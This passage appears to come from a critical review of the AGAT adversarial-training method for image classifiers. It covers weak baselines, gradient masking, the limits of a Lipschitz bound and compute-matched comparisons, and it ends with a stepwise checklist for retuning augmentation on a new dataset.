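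When AGAT and random selection each attacked 20 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, AGAT's robust accuracy was 6.5 points higher. The choice of images therefore affected the result in this setup.

The claim that AGAT beats full adversarial training is much weaker, because the baselines are poor. Li and Spratling's ordinary baseline reached 48.21 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same network under a stronger attack, almost 10 points more than AGAT's best result. On Tiny ImageNet, their baseline reached 20.19 percent, compared with 13.70 for AGAT. Asante and colleagues also didn't test against AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so gradient masking could account for part of AGAT's lead.

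Full adversarial training took twice as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, even though the datasets have the same number of images of the same size and AGAT took about 16 minutes on each. The CIFAR-10 baseline may therefore have trained for fewer epochs, which would help explain its low accuracy.

Asante and colleagues also prove that the score can't exceed the network's local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in its output per unit of change in the input within a neighbourhood of an image. The proof requires the augmented copy to lie within that neighbourhood. Crops and erasing change many pixels by far more than 8/255, so the theorem doesn't apply to the region the attacker can reach. Experiments are needed to test whether the score identifies images vulnerable to small changes.

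A fairer test would also compare methods at equal compute. An attack step takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and a weight update about as much as three. Training with a 10-step attack on every image therefore takes about 23 forward passes per image, while AGAT at 20 percent takes about 9, including two for the score. A 3-step attack on every image also takes about 9. Someone with limited compute should first try the 3-step attack with ordinary augmentation and early stopping, and adopt AGAT only if it does better under AutoAttack.

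### A retuning order for a new dataset

1. Look at about 100 augmented images and remove any transformation that changes the label or produces images that could never occur in the test set. Convert every strength given in pixels to a share of the image size.
2. Set the perturbation budget for the application. If training is unstable, lower the learning rate or increase the budget gradually over the first epochs.
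3. If the classes differ greatly in size, switch to balanced softmax before tuning the augmentation, and track robust accuracy for each class.
4. Train a light baseline with simple crops, plus flips where they preserve the label. Compare its best and final robust accuracy on held-out images.
5. If robust accuracy falls by several points, add variety and then strengthen the cropping and erasing. If it hardly falls, keep the augmentation light and spend the compute on a larger network or better data.
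6. Test CutMix separately where each image shows one main object. Leave it until last for images with several labelled objects or digits.
7. Retune the length of the weight average and the TRADES weight β for the chosen augmentation, then run AutoAttack on the baseline and the final model.
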